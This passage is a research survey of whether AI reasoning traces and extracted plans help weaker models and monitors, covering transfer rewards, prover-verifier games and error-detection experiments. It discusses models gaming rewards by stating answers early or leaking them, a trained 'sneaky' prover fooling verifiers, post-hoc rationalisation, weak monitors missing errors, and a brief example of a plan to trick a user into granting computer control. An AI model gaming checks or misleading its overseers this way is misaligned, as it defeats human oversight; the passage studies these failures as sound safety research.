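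D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero if they are equal. Suppose a trace has four tokens, and the probability of answering "60 km/h" after each one is 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. CIR is then about 0.30 with base-2 logarithms. If the probability is already 0.9 after the first token and stays there, CIR is 0, because the rest of the trace made no difference to the answer.

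Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), the score for the verifier test, is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer with and without the question, and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues call this measure permissive because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step. A trace can also pass by repeating the question, so they devised a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question too.

A trace written after the fact can contain everything a reader needs (high sufficiency) even though the model would have given the same answer without it (no causal importance). A good plan can have low sufficiency. "Find the relative speed, then add the runner's speed" may help a weak agent solve the train problem, but it contains no numbers, so a verifier that has not seen the question cannot calculate the answer. Plan transfer and SR therefore measure different things, although both test whether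 the text is useful to another model.

In their main experiment with a small model, traces often had little influence on the answer. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks, which suggests that the model's answers to those tasks were largely determined before it wrote any reasoning.

Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer directly, with no written reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, it did about 5 percentage points better on average than the version trained to reason. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the version trained to reason did 18 points better. This is good evidence that the reasoning was unnecessary on the first group of tasks. A low CIR also removes one of the main reasons to believe that the traces were true, though they still could be, since a model could work out an answer internally and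 then describe that process accurately.

### Which steps mattered

A plan is supposed to keep the steps that mattered and drop the rest, so whoever extracts it has to tell them apart. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader can do this from the text of a trace. They measured the importance of a step by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

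advantage of a step = (chance of reaching the final answer after the step) − (chance before it)

To estimate these chances, they had the model continue 50 times from each point in its trace and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

In one attempt at a geometry problem, the model twice considered whether it had made a mistake, in two sentences that looked equally important on the page. The first time, it suspected the way it had set up the problem, and its chance of reaching the final answer did not change. The second time, it suspected the coordinates of a point and found a sign error, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

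In the main test, only about 2% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B with its extended thinking mode off were consequential. Du and colleagues asked four language models to rate the steps, and also trained versions of these models to find the consequential ones. Noise in the measurements of importance limits how accurate even a perfect judge could appear. The researchers estimated this limit by using half of the continuations to predict the results of the other half.

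The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the limit. The trained judges did much better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. When they selected the 0.5% of steps they considered most important, 55% to 60% of the selected steps in those traces were consequential, close to the limit. In traces that ended in a correct answer, only 8% to 16% were consequential, compared with a limit of 72%. The trained judges may have done better on wrong answers partly because the consequential step in those traces is often the one where the model states its answer, which is easy to spot.

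This is a problem for plan extraction, because the plans in a transfer test usually come from successful solutions. An extractor that reads the trace of such a solution may miss the steps that decided the outcome. The plan can still transfer well, because a weak agent does not need the same steps. In the geometry problem, the strong agent needed to find its sign error, but a weak agent that places the point correctly from the start doesn't need to know about the error. Leaving the error out makes the plan a better guide to the solution, even though the plan then records less accurately how the strong agent found it.

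A step can also help one model more than another. Du and colleagues note that some earlier work estimated the value of steps by having a different model complete the solution, which assumes that a step has the same value for both models. They avoided this assumption by having the original model complete the solution. A plan-transfer test can only measure how much a step helps the weak agent.

A step can be necessary and still have a low advantage. If a model always remembers to convert metres per second to km/h in the train problem, writing down the conversion doesn't change its chance of success. Du and colleagues give a similar example with a logical expression, in which the model has to work out each part but reaches the correct answer from any point in its trace. CIR could give the opposite result in both cases, because it makes the model answer before it has done the remaining work.

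The same distinction matters for another conclusion by Du and colleagues. Turning on the thinking mode of Qwen3-1.7B raised the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But each continuation included the rest of the model's reasoning, so the result may only mean that the model reasons reliably. To show that it already had the answer, they would have had to make it answer immediately, without further reasoning.

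Du and colleagues have clearer evidence of after-the-fact reasoning from moral dilemmas, in which the model judged whether the person telling a story was in the wrong. They chose 100 stories where most people thought the narrator was in the wrong, then added a hint that the narrator was not. With the hint, the model's agreement with the hinted verdict rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In most of the hinted responses, the reasoning justified a verdict that the model was already almost certain to give. Another model might well reach the same verdict after reading that reasoning, although they did not test this.

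### Whether people can follow the reasoning

An article in Fortune (2026) about an AI result in mathematics reports the view that people understand a result if they can work it out again from its main idea. This view suits the transfer test well, because it implies that a person who reproduces a solution from a short plan understands it. But the weak agents in most transfer tests are language models, so success in these tests is evidence about human readers only if people and models find the same reasoning easy to follow.

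Pal and colleagues tested this with 15 computer science and healthcare researchers, who rated reasoning on ten medical calculations for clarity, ease of following and their confidence in having understood it. Two of the four sources of reasoning were single models, GPT-OSS-20B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. The other two were combinations in which two models proposed each sentence and a third chose the one it could best predict. The researchers gave higher ratings to the sources whose reasoning produced more agreement between models. Accuracy after transfer was a weaker predictor of the ratings.

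This is the best direct support for using models as substitutes for human readers, but it is weak. The correlation is based on only four sources. Accuracy after transfer ranged only from 38% to 40%, so the study could hardly have detected a relationship between accuracy and readability. The statistical tests also treated 375 pairs of ratings from the same 15 people as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

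The participants also judged the reasoning without using it. Pal and colleagues explain that many lacked the medical knowledge to do the calculations themselves. A person can feel sure they have followed an argument and still be unable to apply it, so the study measured how readable the reasoning seemed. Asking people to solve problems with the reasoning, as in the teaching experiments, would be a stronger test.

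Their data also include a possible counterexample. Of the five single models in the first table, GPT-OSS-20B gave the others the largest boost in accuracy, but people rated its reasoning the least clear of the four sources. It scored 1.16 points below DAPO-Qwen-32B on a five-point clarity scale, even though the two helped other models almost equally. Pal and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at its lowest reasoning setting, so its traces may have been too terse for people but detailed enough for models.

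Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found a larger mismatch when they used traces as training material. They trained four small models to answer questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. Each model learned from one of several kinds of text:

- full reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words
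- explanations written after the answer was known
- short, correct traces that a program had built from the relevant facts in the passage

The full traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program's correct traces and the deliberately incorrect traces were among the worst.

One hundred other people then rated the four kinds of text, 25 per kind. Their ratings put the four in almost the reverse order. DeepSeek-R1's full traces averaged about 3.4 out of 5 for interpretability, while the other three kinds scored between 4.2 and 4.9 on every question. The program's traces did best overall. People also found DeepSeek-R1's traces much more mentally demanding, rating them 4.65 out of 5, compared with less than 3 for the others. Everyone saw the same five questions, so the exact ratings might change with other examples, but the difference is large.

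These results do not contradict those of Pal and colleagues, because learning from traces is different from reading one in a prompt. In training, a model adjusts its weights to imitate thousands of traces, then has to write its own reasoning for a new question. Long traces may teach it useful habits, such as checking each fact in turn. A trace in a prompt leaves the weights unchanged and has to help with the question at hand. A short trace that picks out the relevant fact might help a lot there, even though it teaches the model little about finding such facts by itself.

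The study by Bhambri and colleagues is therefore a counterexample to the general idea that people can read reasoning that is useful to models, but it is only indirect evidence about plan transfer. Its summaries are closer to extracted plans than its traces are, and people rated them highly, which is encouraging for anyone who wants people to read plans. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, so their clarity shows that a model can turn a tiring trace into readable text and is little evidence of how readable the original reasoning was.

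### A correct proof that nobody has followed

Mathematics now has an example of the reverse case, an argument that is certainly valid but that people may not be able to follow. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes (shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions). Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, defines Δ(d, n) as the largest number of edges in a shortest path between two corners of any d-dimensional polytope with n facets (faces of the highest dimension). In a cube, for example, d is 3, n is 6, and opposite corners are three edges apart. The conjecture held that Δ(d, n) never exceeds some fixed polynomial in d and n, such as n² or dn³. The disproof constructs polytopes whose shortest paths eventually exceed any such polynomial.

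The proof is 57 pages long (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*) and comes with a version in Lean, a computer language in which a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepts the result because of the Lean check and mentions not having looked at the proof. Kalai reports that the mathematician Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study this and related results. So the experts were confident that the theorem was true before they had worked through the reasons for it.

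Lean's checker is in one respect an ideal weak reader, since neither a plausible gap nor a persuasive style can lead it to accept a proof. The main doubt about a weak agent's success with a plan is that the agent may have supplied the hard part itself, and this doubt doesn't arise when the checker accepts a proof. But the proof has to spell out every detail. The checker can't check an abstract plan, which is useful only to a reader who can fill gaps.

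A proof that is hard to read may still contain a simple idea. In August 2026, Lech Mazur used an AI tool to prove Sendov's conjecture, and Lean verified the proof. The conjecture is that if all the zeros of a polynomial lie within distance 1 of the origin in the complex plane, then each zero has a critical point, where the derivative is zero, within distance 1 of it. For example, z² − 1 has zeros at 1 and −1, and its critical point is at 0, exactly 1 away from both.

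Terence Tao had earlier proved Sendov's conjecture for polynomials of sufficiently high degree, so he was about as well prepared as any reader could be. In Tao (2026), *A digestion of the proof of Sendov's conjecture*, he reports that he still needed several days and a great deal of help from AI to simplify the argument and bring out its main ideas. The proof turned out to be remarkably elementary, and it also established a stronger conjecture. If a weak agent had failed with the original text, the ideas would have seemed harder than they were. But the clear version is partly Tao's work, and a good plan may likewise be partly the extractor's.

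Recognising the ideas in a proof does not guarantee that it is correct either. In December 2026, OpenAI released two AI-written disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns whether certain four-dimensional shapes are ordinary spheres. The first follows a programme that the mathematician Kim Morrison had helped develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) is delighted to see the programme used but jokes that "maybe it is nonsense", because nobody has checked that argument in Lean. The other disproof uses different methods and has a Lean proof, so the conjecture is false whether or not the first argument works. Morrison has started a Lean version of the first and is asking other mathematicians, and their AI systems, to help finish it.

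## Rewarding a model for reasoning that others can use

Developers can build the transfer test into training by rewarding a model whenever a weaker model succeeds with its reasoning. This changes what a success means, because the model can now adapt to the test. It has no such chance when an evaluator tests traces it wrote for another purpose. Training makes any behaviour that earns the reward more common, whether or not it makes the text more legible. A model might learn to set out its steps clearly, but it might also learn to state its answer sooner.

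### Rewarding a weaker model's success

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, add a transfer reward to ordinary reinforcement learning and call the method RLTR. The model in training writes a full trace and an answer. The training program cuts the trace at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, then gives the problem and the text before the cut to a smaller receiver model, whose weights never change. The receiver continues the reasoning once. The full reward is

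R = 0.1 × R_answer + 1.0 × R_transfer + R_format

R_answer is 1 if the model's own answer is correct, R_transfer is 1 if the receiver's answer is correct, and R_format encourages a valid layout. Ordinary training leaves out R_transfer.

The receiver's success therefore counts ten times as much as the model's own. Suppose one attempt at the train problem correctly reaches 60 km/h, but the receiver fails to finish it correctly from the cut. Apart from the format reward, that attempt earns 0.1. Another attempt makes an error in its last line and gives the wrong answer, 27.5, but the cut comes before the error and the receiver finishes correctly. That attempt earns 1.0.

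Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 competition problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as the receiver. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training. A majority vote counts as correct if the most common of 64 answers is right.

| Problem set | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, RLTR | Majority vote before training | Majority vote, ordinary training | Majority vote, RLTR |
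|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% | 82.6% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% | 93.3% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 21.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 67.5% |

RLTR did better throughout, but some of the differences are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 3.2-point accuracy gain is about one problem. On MATH-500, the majority-vote gain is ten problems out of 500. The accuracy gain there is 0.8 points, or 0.2 if ordinary training scored 76.8%, as another table in the paper shows. The abstract gives a 3.6-point gain for votes over 64 answers, but the results give that figure for votes over 16.

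These are gains in accuracy and consistency, not in legibility. The experiments had no human readers. Lee and colleagues print two correct solutions to the same problem and point out that the ordinarily trained model's solution includes an inconsistent step. One pair of solutions is little evidence of how readable the traces are in general.

RLTR's traces also transferred better than those from ordinary training at every cutoff tested. But the reader in this test was Qwen2.5-3B, the model that had supplied the reward. Using a reader that took no part in the training would have made the test better.

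### Early answers and shared habits

A model can increase its transfer reward by stating its answer earlier in its reasoning. The strong agents that Roytburg and colleagues studied typically stated their answer about 88% of the way through a correct trace. Only about 3% of RLTR's random cuts would reveal an answer placed there. If training moved the answer to the halfway point, two-thirds of the cuts would reveal it, and the receiver could copy it.

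Adding a long check after the answer has the same effect as finding the answer sooner, because the position of the cut depends on the length of the trace. Checking may be a good habit, but it would raise the reward without making the derivation any clearer.

Cutting at random points stops a model from preparing for one fixed cut, but it doesn't stop the model from stating the answer early. RLTR's traces transferred better even when the receiver saw only the first 10% to 30% of a trace, where a stated answer is less likely, which suggests that early answers don't fully explain the improvement. Lee and colleagues think these openings contained more useful structure. They could check this by excluding every prefix that contains the answer.

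The reward may also favour habits the two models share. When Lee and colleagues replaced the receiver with a Llama model of about the same size, the trained Qwen model reached 74.0% accuracy on MATH-500 and 82.0% by majority vote, no better than with ordinary training. With a Qwen receiver half the size, it reached 77.6% and 82.8%. A model may be better at continuing text from a related model, or the Llama receiver may have been worse at mathematics and given noisier feedback.

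When both models came from the Llama family, the majority-vote score rose from 59.8% with ordinary training to 63.4% with RLTR, but accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.0%. The gain in consistency therefore seems to generalize better than the gain in accuracy. If either gain depends on habits the models share, it may not extend to human readers.

### Explaining a solution that the writer already has

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, reward explanations directly. Their Reinforcement-Learned Teacher receives a problem together with its solution, and writes an explanation that leads from one to the other. These explanations then serve as training material for other models. During the teacher's own training, a student model scores each explanation:

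R = U − 3S

U measures how well the student can predict the solution after reading the explanation. It is the average log-probability the student assigns to the solution's tokens, plus 0.01 times the lowest single-token log-probability.

S measures how surprising the explanation is to a student model given only the problem and the explanation so far. At each token, the Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the student's predictions with those of the teacher model, which is also given the solution. The divergence is zero when the predictions match. S is the average divergence plus 0.01 times the largest.

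If the teacher begins its explanation of the train problem with "The answer is 60", U will be high because the student can copy the answer. But before reading "60", the student might have given it a probability of only 5%, while the teacher was almost certain of it. The divergence at that token would be about 3.0. Once the explanation has reached "12.5 × 3.6 =", the student might give "45" a probability of 90%, and the divergence would be only about 0.1. S therefore penalises a leaked answer and favours steps that the student could almost have taken alone.

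This comes close to measuring legibility for a particular reader, but predictable text is not always clear. Repetition is easy to predict, and a long stretch of easy text can lower the average enough to hide a difficult jump. Cetin and colleagues include the largest divergence in S so that such jumps count, and they penalise explanations over a length limit. Some of their teachers produced repetitive, overlong explanations when the parts of the reward were not properly balanced.

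The explanations made good training material. Cetin and colleagues trained students on the output of a teacher with 7 billion parameters and compared them with models that the company Bespoke Labs had trained on edited traces from the far larger DeepSeek-R1, for the same set of problems. Across AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a set of graduate-level science questions, the student with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5%, and the Bespoke Labs model of the same size averaged 46.6%. With 32 billion parameters, the averages were 73.2% and 71.5%.

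The reward also predicted which explanations would be useful. Before training the teacher with reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues had it write 16 explanations of each problem, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. The correlation between rank and the students' results was above 0.89. This is strong evidence for explanations written before that training, but the correlation could be weaker once the teacher has learned to maximise the reward.

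None of this shows that people would find the explanations readable. In the experiment by Bhambri and colleagues described earlier, people found the traces most useful for training the hardest to interpret. The teacher and students were also all Qwen models.

An overseer also can't learn from the explanations how a model found an answer, because the teacher was given the solution. U depends on the student's confidence in that solution, so a persuasive explanation of a wrong solution could receive just as much reward.

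### Training a plan writer and a solver together

The plans of Qu and colleagues described earlier came from o4-mini, but their full method, RLAD, trains a model to write the plans. This writer reads a problem and proposes a plan, which a solver based on Qwen3-1.7B then uses to attempt the problem. The writer's reward is the solver's success rate, and the solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. Because the writer proposes its plan before either model has solved the problem, the plan is advice rather than a summary of completed reasoning.

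The model writing the plan could earn its reward by solving the problem and putting the answer in the plan. Qu and colleagues instruct it not to do this and use a judge model to check for leaked answers.

The solver could learn to ignore the plans. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues include some problems without a plan and give no reward for them, even if the answer is correct. The solver can therefore earn reward only on problems that come with plans, while training on the others only keeps it close to its original behaviour. Two versions without this safeguard scored 36.5% and 37.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 42.5% for the full method. The full method also introduced problems in order of difficulty, which accounts for part of the difference.

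Training changed how well the solver could use a plan. Plans lowered the solver's score on AIME 2025 from 37.9% to 34.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning, but raised it from 38.0% to 42.5% after RLAD. On two other sets of problems, plans raised the RLAD solver's score by only about one point.

A plan's success with this solver therefore depends partly on the solver's training. Two models that train together might also develop conventions that no other reader understands. Qu and colleagues tested the plans on o4-mini, which had not trained with the writer, and its accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.8%, so the plans evidently did not rely only on such conventions. However, the writer had first learned from plans that o4-mini wrote, so o4-mini was not an entirely independent reader.

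### Adding a prover that misleads

RLTR, Reinforcement-Learned Teachers and RLAD all reward a writer for helping a reader reach the right answer, but none trains the reader to resist a convincing argument for a wrong one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this earlier, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge whether the solutions were correct.

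The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its misleading role ("sneaky" in the paper). The verifier then trains on solutions from both roles, and the process repeats for several rounds.

The aim is for the prover's solutions to be checkable, which Kirchner and colleagues define by two conditions:

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
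- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind.

Real models can meet these conditions only approximately. As training progressed, the misleading prover usually needed more steps to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also trained new misleading provers, separate from the helpful one, and the later verifiers were harder for these to fool too.

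Kirchner and colleagues also asked 75 human contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. A prover trained only for correct answers began solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text. The contractors judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately than the original model's. With solutions from the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover was much better at mathematics.

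This is direct evidence that training against a small model can keep text checkable by people. The evidence comes from short, standard problems and hurried readers, so it may not apply to longer arguments.

The improvement came with a loss of accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

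The misleading prover's errors also became harder to spot. In one late example, two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the areas correctly, but gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to 4 gallons, or $100 each. The correct value is 2.875, so they need 3 gallons, or $75 each. In a small pilot study, contractors became worse at judging the misleading prover's solutions over successive rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the result.

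The method worked only with verifiers in a certain range of sizes. Results were similar when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced text with no substance. In one solution to a problem about ages, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce useful notations, then gave an answer of 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover also led to poor legibility, perhaps because the misleading prover could predict the verifier's mistakes.

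Even a verifier of suitable size can rely on style instead of checking the reasoning if helpful and misleading solutions look different. Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small model to tell the helpful role from the misleading one. With their preferred reward, the small model was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to guessing in the last. With another reward, which put more weight on matching the role and less on convincing the verifier, the roles stayed easy to distinguish and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool.

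They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. This made the verifiers somewhat more robust, but contractors in the pilot did not judge the solutions significantly better.

### Rewriting a finished solution

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could reason freely while another rewrote the first model's reasoning as a readable proof. This might avoid the loss of accuracy. It would also remove the pressure on the original trace, because they feared that such pressure could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

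Kim and Lee tested this idea in a decoupled version of the game. They trained a solver for accuracy, then left it unchanged. A translator rewrote each of its solutions to convince a verifier, but had to keep the solver's final answer. A misleading translator argued for a wrong answer instead. The solver and translators were based on Llama-2-7B and the verifier on Qwen2-1.5B, so habits shared within a model family are less likely to explain the verifier's judgements here.

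The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy (56.9%) was almost the same as the solver's (57.0%). Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached only 22.3%. Translation therefore avoided the loss of accuracy, but the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee point out that the prover in their version could not reason before writing its proof, which could explain part of its low score.

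It is less certain whether the translations are more legible. Kim and Lee observed that they became shorter and more structured, but did not test them on people.

They call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer. This is a much weaker requirement than describing how the solver reached that answer. A translator could discard the solver's working and write a new proof without being penalized, so a clear translation may show the translator's reasoning rather than the solver's.

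The translator also has to keep the solver's answer when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. The reward only partly discourages convincing translations of these wrong answers. If the verifier rates one as more convincing than the average of four attempts, the translator loses points in proportion to the difference. If the verifier rates it as less convincing than average, the translator always loses 2 points, which is more than it can lose by being convincing. The translator therefore does best when its argument for the wrong answer is slightly more convincing than average.

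### Useful for training but not better reasoning

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, found that a reward can produce a more accurate model without favouring traces that contain better reasoning. They compared two scores that rank traces with equally correct answers. Self-Certainty is high when the model predicts each next token confidently. UID-Conj is high when the model's uncertainty varies widely over the whole trace but changes smoothly from one part to the next. Both scores use only the model's own predictions, so neither is a transfer reward.

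A judge model rated correct traces for validity, completeness, consistency and relevance. For Qwen3-1.7B, traces selected by Self-Certainty beat randomly chosen correct traces 13.2 percentage points more often than they lost. Traces selected by UID-Conj lost 7.7 points more often than they won.

Training gave the opposite ranking. Gwak and Ritter trained the model on its own correct traces and gave more weight to those with higher scores. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 29.5% with UID-Conj, 28.1% with Self-Certainty and 27.6% with equal weights. UID-Conj's advantage over equal weights is unlikely to be due to chance.

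The study shows that a score can improve training without selecting the traces that a judge considers best. The higher accuracy from RLTR and the better students from Reinforcement-Learned Teachers are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. The study used one model judge and no human readers, and the judged traces came from different problems than the training traces, so it does not show that worse reasoning teaches more.

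An extra score might help training for reasons unrelated to what it measures. RLTR compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all eight are correct and properly formatted, ordinary training gives them equal rewards and reinforces none of them. Any additional score that varies among them puts some above average, so training can reinforce those.

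Gwak and Ritter tested for this in another experiment, which mainly rewarded agreement among the model's answers. Average accuracy was 25.5% with no extra score, 26.0% with a random one and 27.6% with UID-Conj. UID-Conj's advantage over the random score could be due to chance.

Breaking ties might also explain part of RLTR's faster learning. It reached the same accuracy as ordinary training in about 2.5 times fewer training steps. As a stricter control, Gwak and Ritter suggest shuffling the extra scores among attempts with the same answer. In RLTR, shuffling the transfer rewards among correct attempts at the same problem would still break the ties, but the rewards would no longer depend on which trace had helped the receiver.

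## What the test can tell a weaker overseer

Suppose a strong agent solves a problem that its overseer could not, and a weaker model reproduces the result from the strong agent's plan. The overseer can treat this as a reason to accept the solution only if an argument like the following works.

1. The weak agent can use the plan to reach the result.
2. So it understands the plan.
3. So it would notice a serious flaw in the plan.
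4. So its approval is evidence that the plan is sound.

Using a plan successfully is doubtful evidence of understanding it, because the wheel builders and the children at the puzzle box succeeded without knowing why their actions worked. But an overseer mainly needs a reader that would notice a mistake, and an experimenter can test for that without deciding what counts as understanding.

### Using a trace and checking it

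Roytburg and colleagues tested whether weak models are better at checking traces from the strong agents whose traces help them most. They measured help by first-order transfer utility, the average success rate of weak models that continue from partial traces. They gave three weak monitors a problem with a complete trace and asked them to answer only "yes" if the reasoning was fully correct or "no" if it contained any mistake. The results cover eleven strong agents.

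Some of the wrong traces contained natural errors. These traces were the strong agents' own failed attempts at problems that most of the agents got wrong. Others contained planted errors, which Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted into correct traces. In an example the researchers wrote for Gemini, a shopper buys four apples at $2 each and two oranges at $3 each. The altered solution gives the cost of the oranges as $5, so the total is $13 instead of $14.

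Natural errors are more realistic, but differences in difficulty can distort the comparison between strong agents. Planted errors allow a comparison on the same problems, but Gemini's mistakes may not resemble the ones strong agents make.

Precision is the share of flagged traces that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong traces that the monitor flags. Suppose a monitor reads 100 wrong traces and 100 correct ones, and flags 60 of the wrong ones and 15 of the correct ones. Its precision is 60/75, or 80%, so one in five of its flags is a false alarm. Its recall is 60%, so it misses 40 of the wrong traces.

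The table shows how strongly the strong agents' transfer utility correlated with the precision and recall of one monitor, Phi-3-Mini.

| Problems and type of error | Precision | Precision, controlling for trace length | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, planted | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| MATH, natural | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| LSAT, planted | 0.82 | 0.73 | −0.32 |
| LSAT, natural | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
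| GPQA, planted | 0.77 | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| GPQA, natural | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.69 |

On MATH, more helpful traces went with fewer false alarms and, less strongly, with fewer missed errors. Error detection varied widely between strong agents, with Phi-3-Mini catching 81% of DeepSeek-R1's natural errors but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's, the most accurate model in the study. The link with precision is less certain for natural errors, because a correlation of 0.48 across eleven models could easily be due to chance.

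When errors were planted in the LSAT traces, transfer utility correlated with precision but not with recall. The recall figures appear to come from only 30 to 50 wrong traces per strong agent, so the experiment could have missed a modest relationship. With natural errors, recall rose with transfer utility, but the correlation fell to 0.01 after the researchers controlled for length. On GPQA, no relationship with transfer utility remained for any monitor after the same control.

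The results for another monitor, Llama-3.2-1B, directly challenge the argument. On MATH, it and Phi-3-Mini benefited from largely the same strong agents' traces (a correlation of 0.80), and each solved about 21% of the problems alone. But as a monitor, Phi-3-Mini had a balanced accuracy of 87% on planted errors and 79% on natural ones, while Llama had 40% and 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong traces a monitor flags and the share of correct traces it approves, so guessing gives 50%.

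Llama also caught fewer planted errors in traces from strong agents with higher transfer utility (correlation −0.75). Traces that are easier to continue may also be more convincing, even when they contain errors. Phi-3-Mini's results show that a model can check many solutions it could not have found, but Llama's show that a model that can use a trace can't always check it reliably.

### Why the subjects differ

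A monitor can check a MATH trace largely from its text. If a step gives the total for two $3 oranges as $5, the monitor only has to multiply to find the error. When a strong agent writes out more steps, the monitor has more claims it can check and fewer gaps it might mistake for errors. This would explain why the same traces help weak models continue the reasoning and weak monitors judge it.

Science questions often depend on facts that the trace does not establish. In another of the researchers' examples, an electron moves at half the speed of light. The correct calculation uses 1 − 0.5², but the altered one uses 1 − 0.5, and the later arithmetic follows correctly from it. A reader who does not know that the formula squares the speed has no reason to object. The trace could still help that reader reach an answer, because it supplies the formula. All three monitors were close to guessing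 on GPQA, with balanced accuracy between 51% and 57%.

Roytburg and colleagues suggest that, on the LSAT, a helpful trace can prevent false alarms without enabling a weak monitor to find the errors. This is plausible for planted errors, on which Phi-3-Mini's balanced accuracy was 65%. But its balanced accuracy was 83% on natural errors, so its difficulty may have been due more to the kind of error than to the subject.

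These results are correlations, and Roytburg and colleagues warn that raising a model's transfer utility might not make the model easier to monitor. The length of the reasoning might affect both. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites a finding by Guan and colleagues (2025) that monitors generally do better with longer reasoning. Stating the answer sooner could also raise transfer utility without giving a monitor anything more to check.

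Some of the false alarms may also have been justified. The monitors had to look for any mistake, but the researchers classified the original traces by their final answers, so a monitor that correctly flagged a bad step in a trace with the right answer would have lost precision. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines such traces in grade-school mathematics.

### How much a success should change the overseer's mind

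A weak agent that misses many flaws can still provide some evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the agent succeeds with sound plans compared with flawed ones, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 plans are sound and 100 contain a serious flaw. The weak agent reproduces the strong agent's result with 80% of the sound plans and 60% of the flawed ones, which makes 720 + 60 = 780 successes. Of these, 720 come from sound plans, so a success raises the overseer's confidence only from 90% to 92.3%. The same calculation in odds is

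odds after success = odds before × (success rate with sound plans / success rate with flawed plans)

The odds start at 9 to 1 and rise to 12 to 1, because 9 × 80/60 = 12. In the next table, only the success rate with flawed plans changes.

| Success rate with flawed plans (invented data) | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 60% | 92.3% | 81.8% |
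| 30% | 96.0% | 72.0% |
| 10% | 98.6% | 66.7% |

If the weak agent succeeds equally often with sound and flawed plans, the overseer learns nothing from its success. Lowering its success rate with flawed plans from 60% to 30% raises the overseer's confidence that a plan is sound after a success from 92.3% to 96.0%. Raising its success rate with sound plans from 80% to 100% would increase that confidence only to 93.8%. More detailed plans might not help, because if they raised both success rates by a fifth, to 96% and 72%, confidence would stay at 92.3%.

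The same calculation applies to a monitor's approval. Suppose that 90% of traces are correct and that the monitor approves 90% of the correct ones (both figures are invented). If it misses 65% of the errors, as Phi-3-Mini did with GPT-OSS-120B's natural errors on MATH, its approval raises confidence that a trace is correct from 90% to 92.6%. If it misses 19%, as it did with DeepSeek-R1's, approval raises confidence to 97.7%.

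Using more weak agents helps if their mistakes are independent. If five agents with success rates of 80% and 60% all reproduced a result independently, confidence would rise to 97.4%. But models often agree on the same wrong answer after reading the same reasoning, so the real increase would be smaller.

A plan can be "sound" and still be one the overseer should reject. For example, a weak agent could successfully carry out a plan to trick a user into granting control of a computer. Its success would be evidence only that the plan was effective.

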